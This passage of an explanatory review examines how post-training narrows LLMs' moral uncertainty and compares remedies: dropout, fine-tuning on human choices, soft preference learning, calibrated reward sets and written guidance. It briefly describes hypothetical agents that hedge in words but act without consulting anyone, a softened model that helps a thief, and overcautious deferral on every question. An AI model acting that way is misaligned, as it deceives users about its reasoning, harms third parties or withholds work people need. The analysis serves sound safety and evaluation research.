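Majority amplification could explain the omission bias, because people often have it too. If 60% of raters prefer the cautious reply, the formula turns this into 98% at β = 0.1. It is a weaker explanation for the bias towards "no", which people barely show. Raters might have rewarded "no" for another reason, perhaps because it is usually the safe reply to a harmful request, and the model might then have come to favour "no" in dilemmas too. This is a guess, but it fits a warning in the paper, quoted by the news site 404 Media, that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tries to separate the effects of stance, position, word and verdict.

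Like a position bias, a bias towards "no" can make a model look uncertain when its answers have narrowed. If chatbot tuning makes a model answer "no" to each of the nurse's two questions 88% of the time, its average over the two is still an even split. Only the entropy within each wording shows that its answers have become more predictable.

### One verdict, or both sides every time

Post-training can also narrow a model's replies to a single noncommittal answer. Slocum and colleagues extend their result to more than two replies, and the extension shows how this could happen. Suppose 30% of raters most like a reply telling the man to report his father, 25% most like a reply telling him not to, and 45% most like a balanced reply that sets out both sides. With an even start and β = 0.1:

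| Reply | Raters' favorite | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| Report him | 30% | 1.7% |
| Don't report him | 25% | 0.3% |
| Both sides | 45% | 98.0% |

The entropy of the replies falls from 1.58 bits in the starting model to 0.15 after post-training. By that measure the model has almost no uncertainty left, yet nearly every reply describes the question as difficult. If the researcher then rules out the balanced reply, 86% of the model's replies advise the man to report his father. This example assumes that raters who like the balanced reply would otherwise split between the two verdicts in the same proportions as everyone else, which may not be true.

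The two kinds of narrowing affect users differently. A model that nearly always answers "report him" leaves out the other view. A model that always presents both sides does not help the man decide, and it may convey equal doubt about every question. Even a balanced reply can favor one side through the order of the arguments or the space it gives them. Dierking and colleagues count such framing, including which views a reply mentions, among the ways a default can appear.

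Asking a model about clear moral cases can show whether it gives balanced answers regardless of the question. If it presents both sides when asked whether to stop for a pedestrian, its balance on euthanasia is weak evidence that it recognizes a hard question. Requiring it to choose between two verdicts can then show whether it has a firm preference despite its balanced replies. Mahajan and colleagues found that Llama models were often neutral about abstract values but decided most concrete dilemmas, which suggests that the gap between a model's balanced replies and its choices can be large.

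None of these studies directly measures how post-training changes a model's moral uncertainty. Measuring this would require the base model and the version saved after each stage of post-training. A researcher would give each version the same contested and clear dilemmas, in several wordings, and record the probability of each verdict and of a noncommittal reply. The clear dilemmas are especially important for the base model, which may spread its probability across verdicts because it doesn't treat the text as a question. If it assigns equal probability to stopping and not stopping for the pedestrian, a fall in its entropy during post-training may only mean that it has learned to answer questions.

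## Raising or restoring a model's uncertainty

If post-training has left a model nearly certain about contested questions, a developer can try to restore some of its uncertainty. Making the model uncertain about the right cases is harder than simply raising entropy, since replacing every verdict with a coin flip would maximize entropy.

| Intervention | What it changes | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
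| Random noise | The model's internal calculations, each time it runs | Trolley-style dilemmas |
| Fine-tuning on people's answers | The model's weights, using examples of human choices | Kidney allocation, everyday conflicts |
| A new training objective | How strongly preference training favors the majority | Chat, mathematics, factual questions |
| Written guidance | What the developer trains or instructs the model to do | Broad checks of adherence |

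### Noise inside the model

Engineers often train neural networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. They normally turn it off after training, but Kwon and colleagues left it on and applied it to the attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. At a dropout rate of 0.1, a random tenth of these weights become zero, so the same prompt can produce different probabilities each time.

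The researchers tested whether this brought the models closer to people by comparing their preferences on nine dimensions, including age, social status and the number of people at risk. For each dimension, they took from the Moral Machine data how much a feature, such as being young, changes a character's chance of being spared. They estimated the same nine effects from each model's answers to 10,000 random scenarios. They measured the distance between a model and people as the square root of the summed squared differences between these effects, so a lower score means closer agreement.

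| Model | No dropout | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.703 | 0.673 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.808 | 1.663 | 1.300 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.312 | 1.295 | 1.289 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.958 | 0.964 | 1.066 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.170 | 1.262 | 1.291 |

At a rate of 0.1, the distance fell in 24 of the 32 models, rose in seven and stayed the same in one. On average, it fell by about 0.14. The gains mostly persisted when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "Option A" and "Option B", although Llama-3.2-3B's gain shrank from 0.28 to 0.11.

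Kwon and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overconfidence, but dropout hardly changed the models' average uncertainty about individual dilemmas. It did raise the entropy of the average answer, meaning that the models chose "1" and "2" more equally over the whole set of scenarios.

Noise from dropout could move a model closer to people, without making it less sure about any one dilemma, by weakening a bias towards one label. A model that nearly always answers "Case 1" shows almost no preference about age or numbers, because its answer doesn't depend on who is in which lane. With a weaker bias, its answers would reflect its preferences more. This would also explain why the models whose answers came to depend more on the scenario tended to improve more. Presenting every dilemma in both orders, with and without dropout, would test this explanation.

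In some models, dropout changed the preference itself. Qwen3-8B originally tended to save the smaller group, but with dropout it favored the larger one. Most people would welcome this change, but it did not make the model more uncertain.

The researchers also ran a blind check on Qwen3-1.7B, the model with the largest gain. Three annotators answered 100 questions, and the mean squared error between their average choices and the model's fell from 0.369 to 0.263. Assigning a probability of 0.5 to every answer would have given an error of at most 0.25, so the check doesn't show that the model had learned which cases people find hard.

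Dropout made agreement worse on some dimensions, including age and species in some cases. Kwon and colleagues also warn that dropout can make a system's choices more variable, which is undesirable when the stakes are high. They would prefer models to learn moral uncertainty from data.

### Fine-tuning on people's answers

Training on individual human choices can in principle teach a model what share of people choose each option. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose patient A and the training data include all 100 answers. The model's average loss is then the cross-entropy between the distribution of human answers and the model's probabilities, which is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. Unlike preference training with a small β, this objective doesn't reward the model for exaggerating the size of the majority.

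*Who Gets the Kidney?* used this approach with answers from 132 people, who each made 40 choices between two patients. The first 30 choices from each person gave 3,960 training examples, and the last ten were for testing. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They ran the training once with only the two patients as options and once with a coin flip as a third.

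| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |

The figures are the percentage of cases in which each model predicted the human answer. Fine-tuning clearly helped. The models initially chose the lighter drinker less often than people did, but after fine-tuning they chose the lighter drinker about as often. But a decision tree trained only on these choices reached 77.6% accuracy with two options and 64.4% with three, so the language models' broader knowledge seems to have added little.

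Accuracy is also the wrong measure of whether a model's uncertainty has been restored. If people split 60 to 40 between two patients, a model that always picks the majority's choice matches an individual's answer 60% of the time, while a model that reproduces the split by sampling matches only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A developer who selects the most accurate model may therefore select one that has collapsed to the majority answer.

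None of the four models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* flipped a coin before fine-tuning, but afterwards they did so in a substantial share of their answers. However, more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the human respondent had chosen a patient, and they failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the respondent had flipped. The paper concludes that the models did not learn when indecision is appropriate.

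That may be true, but these two figures can't establish it. Each test answer comes from one person, and the prompt doesn't identify that person. Suppose a quarter of people would flip a coin in every case, and a model does so a quarter of the time. The model matches the population exactly, but in 75% of the cases where it flips a coin, the respondent will have chosen a patient, and it will miss 75% of the respondents' flips. It would be fairer to ask many people about each case and compare their rate of coin flips with the model's, case by case. The paper suggests training objectives that match the distribution of human choices instead of predicting single answers.

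Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, had earlier attempted something similar with two datasets from a project called Scruples. One has 10,000 pairs of actions, with annotators' judgments about which action is less ethical. The other has 32,000 conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole, with readers' votes on who was in the wrong. The researchers fine-tuned three small models and compared their probabilities with the human judgments using cross-entropy:

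| Model | Pairs of actions, before | After | Reddit conflicts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.601 |

Fine-tuning improved every score, but the gains on pairs of actions look small. Always predicting 50/50 would give a cross-entropy of 0.693 if the paper uses natural logarithms. After fine-tuning, Zephyr and Mistral are still slightly worse than that, and Llama is only slightly better. On the Reddit conflicts, all three end up better than this baseline. A second measure, which also accounts for uncertainty about the human vote shares, improved by 5% to 32%. Older, smaller language models from the original Scruples project still had better cross-entropy.

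Lower cross-entropy doesn't necessarily mean more appropriate doubt either. One pair in the dataset compares posting amateur work on a piano forum with being angry at a boyfriend for his lack of trust. Although 80% of annotators judged the anger less ethical, Zephyr gave a 98% probability to the piano post being less ethical before fine-tuning. Cross-entropy would fall if that probability dropped to 50%, which would add doubt, but it would also fall if the probability dropped to 2%, which would reverse the verdict with the same confidence. Senthilkumar and colleagues also used majority vote to turn the Reddit votes into "right" or "wrong" labels, which may have removed some of the disagreement they wanted the models to learn.

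### Weakening the pull of the majority

Slocum and colleagues propose changing preference training itself. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model has two parts. One discourages replies that the starting model would have found unlikely, and the other rewards variety. Both parts have the same weight, β, so a developer who lowers β to let the model learn from the ratings also lowers the reward for variety. Their method, soft preference learning, gives variety its own weight, α. Training maximizes

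average score + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀)

where H(π) is the entropy of the trained model's replies and H(π, π₀) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the replies are unlikely under the starting model. With two replies, the optimum is

q/(1 − q) = (q₀/(1 − q₀))^(β/α) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

Here p is the share of raters who prefer reply A, and q₀ and q are its probabilities before and after training. Setting α equal to β gives the standard method. If the starting model is evenly split, the first factor is 1 and only α matters:

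| Raters who prefer A | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |
| 97% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9999% |

At α = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, and the starting model has little influence if β stays small. For example, with β = 0.1, a model that initially gave probability 0.1 to the reply that 80% of raters prefer would end up giving it 0.76.

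Soft preference learning resembles raising the temperature, but it works on whole replies. In theory, its optimum is the ordinary trained model's distribution at a temperature of α/β. For a one-token verdict, the two methods are equivalent. If training with β = 0.1 has turned an 80 to 20 split into odds of about a million to one, a temperature of 10 restores the split, while a temperature of 2 only reduces the odds to about a thousand to one. This may partly explain why a temperature of 2 barely widened GPT-4o's kidney choices. For longer replies, high temperatures applied token by token produce nonsense. Soft preference learning mostly avoids this because likely replies remain more likely than unlikely ones.

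In the main tests, 7-billion-parameter Mistral models trained this way gave more varied chat replies with less loss of quality than the usual temperature adjustment. They also solved more hard mathematics problems when allowed many attempts, although the standard method did better on easy ones. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely on two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU. But these questions have answer keys, and Slocum and colleagues didn't compare the models' probabilities with human votes on moral dilemmas. They also found that quality suffered when α was large, and they recommend a value between β and 1, which still amplifies the majority to some extent.

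*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents disagreement with several reward functions instead of one. Each function has a weight and always scores one of two replies higher. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two replies A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. Suppose three functions have weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If only the first scores A higher on one question, the set represents a 60 to 40 split. If the first and second both score A higher on another question, the set represents an 80 to 20 split.

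A developer would then train a separate language model on each function. The system could show the user several models' answers, pick the model that suits the user's stated preferences, or choose a model at random according to the weights. Showing several answers lets each user see where the models disagree, whereas random choice gives each user one confident answer, so the disagreement is visible only across many users.

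Halpern and colleagues built sets of up to eight functions for four preference datasets, training each new function on the errors left by the earlier ones. Sets of only two to four functions matched the vote shares better than any single function that picks one reply outright. That is a weak baseline, because a function that picks A on a 60 to 40 question has a squared error of 0.16, while an ordinary reward model can express the split through the gap between its scores. Ordinary preference training loses the minority view at the next step, when it trains the language model. The researchers didn't include that step in their experiments and instead had each function rank 100 sample replies.

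None of the four datasets consists of moral dilemmas. One covers summaries of Reddit posts, and another uses scores from models in place of human ratings. The functions also can't be read as ethical theories, or their weights as credences. If two dilemmas both split people 60 to 40, the same 60% may have formed the majority each time, or as few as 20% of people may have been in both majorities. Both populations produce the same vote shares, so many different sets of functions fit the same data. Halpern and colleagues doubt that a model should mirror the population on highly contested issues, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

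### What developers ask for in writing

A developer can also describe the uncertainty it wants a model to have. The blogger rickmossart, in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic suggests that Claude aim for "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions" rather than adopt a fixed ethical framework. This resembles the credences that Ecoffet and Lehman write into their agents, but the quoted document doesn't treat ethics as a calculation. In another passage, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic is less interested in Claude's ethical theorizing than in whether it can act ethically in a specific situation. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) also limits this uncertainty by saying that there are some things Claude should never do.

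It is hard to say what "calibrated" means for moral questions without an answer key. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, distinguishes three goals a developer might have. A model can cover the views that people actually hold, adopt a particular view on request, or give answers in the same proportions as a population. Claude's default of offering balanced perspectives on controversial topics serves the first goal. However, it doesn't specify how probable each view is, so a model could follow it perfectly and still split 99 to 1 when forced to choose. Deciding which views to include also requires judgment, and Lawfare notes Anthropic's admission that its framework is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions".

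Anthropic evaluates how closely its models follow the document. A third-party digest, also called *Claude's Constitution*, describes an evaluation named Constitutional Adherence, which covers seven themes, including honesty, and counts calibration as part of honesty. A general honesty score can't show whether Claude is uncertain about the right moral questions, since a model may be well calibrated about history and overconfident about euthanasia. Sauter and Schirmer's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more relevant, but they date from November 2025, before the January 2026 document. A developer could isolate the effect of the guidance by training two copies of a model, one with the passages on moral uncertainty and one without, and testing both on the same contested and clear dilemmas.

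### Checks for cosmetic doubt

Doubt is cosmetic if it raises a score or changes the tone of a reply without tracking how contested the question is or affecting what the system does. Imagine an agent that helps an elderly woman at home. She falls, isn't badly hurt, and asks the agent not to tell her daughter. Suppose people split 60 to 40 in favor of telling. In a clear case for comparison, a visitor asks the agent to help him empty the woman's bank account. The table gives invented results for the original model and three altered versions:

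| | Original | Softened everywhere | Trained to hedge | Useful doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of telling the daughter | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| The same, over several rewordings | 0.97–0.99 | 0.38–0.77 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.58–0.66 |
| Probability of refusing the visitor | 0.9999 | 0.72 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |
| Replies that call the daughter case difficult | 15% | 15% | 95% | 80% |
| Asks the woman or a supervisor before sending the message | 4% | 5% | 4% | 70% |

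The softened model matches the human vote on the daughter case almost exactly, but it also has a 28% chance of helping the thief. A developer who tested only contested dilemmas would miss the second result and call the model a success. Running the original at a temperature of 10 would give the same two probabilities, 0.60 and 0.72, although they would vary much less with the wording. In theory, a temperature of 10 should restore the raters' split in both cases, but only if the original model's log-odds are proportional to the raters', and real training may stop well before that point. Any method that increases doubt everywhere therefore needs a test on clear cases. Wu and Bodhwani make a similar point about groups, recommending that researchers include questions on which the groups hardly differ, since a method should leave those answers largely unchanged.

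Testers can reword a dilemma to distinguish a model's doubt about the dilemma from its sensitivity to the prompt. Across rewordings, the softened model's probability of telling the daughter ranges from 0.38 to 0.77, so its match with the vote depends partly on the wording. For a model with dropout, testers should also repeat each wording with new random noise to see whether the probability stays near 0.6 or jumps between 0.1 and 0.9. Researchers should test a fine-tuned model on new subjects as well as new wordings. If training on kidney choices teaches a model to choose at random, they should check whether it is also uncertain about who gets a hospital bed, and whether it now chooses at random even when one patient doesn't need the bed.

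A test should also measure movement towards the human answers and not just away from the model's old ones. Wu and Bodhwani give a formula for this that suits any of the four interventions:

Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P₁, P_H)

P₀ and P₁ are the model's answer probabilities before and after the change, P_H is the human distribution, and D measures distance. With two options, D can be the difference in the probability of one of them. In the daughter case, Δ is positive for both the softened model (0.38) and the one with useful doubt (0.36). The model trained to hedge scores 0 because only its wording changed. Averages can hide errors too. If one group favors telling by 80 to 20 and another of equal size favors silence by the same margin, a model that reverses the two groups' views still matches the overall vote.

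The last row of the table concerns action. The model trained to hedge calls the case difficult in 95% of replies, then sends the message without asking anyone. The softened model doesn't ask anyone either, and tells the daughter on some days but keeps quiet on others. To be useful, an agent's doubt should affect whether it acts, asks or defers, especially before a step it can't undo. A set of pairwise calibrated rewards could help if the developer used disagreement between the reward functions as a signal. For instance, the agent might act alone when at least 90% of the weight favors one option and ask a person otherwise.

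Asking isn't always right. If the woman has stopped breathing, waiting for a supervisor could kill her, and an agent that defers on every moral question is of little use. Testers should therefore vary how much harm a delay would cause and whether the action is reversible, and count unnecessary questions as errors. *Who Gets the Kidney?* recommends that systems log each deferral for human review, and these logs would also provide the data for counting unnecessary questions.

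### The cost of doubt about clear wrongs

Amplifying the majority suppresses rater errors, and these interventions can undo that. Suppose 3% of raters pick the wrong reply to the visitor's request because they misread it or click carelessly. Standard preference training with β = 0.1 reduces that reply to a negligible probability. Soft preference learning at α = 1 keeps it at 3%, so the model would help the thief in about 3,000 of every 100,000 such conversations. At α = 0.5, it would do so in about 100.

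Even a little extra doubt can make a model easier to talk into something wrong. Suppose a manipulative argument lowers the log-odds of refusing by 2. A refusal probability of 0.9999 would fall only to 0.999, but one of 0.9 would fall to 0.55. A developer who wants a model to be less certain about whether to tell the daughter therefore has to avoid making it less certain about the bank account. One way is to make some prohibitions absolute, so that the model doesn't weigh them against other considerations, as Anthropic does with the things Claude should never do. Someone still has to decide which wrongs are clear enough for that list, and a mistake would make the model treat a contested question as settled.
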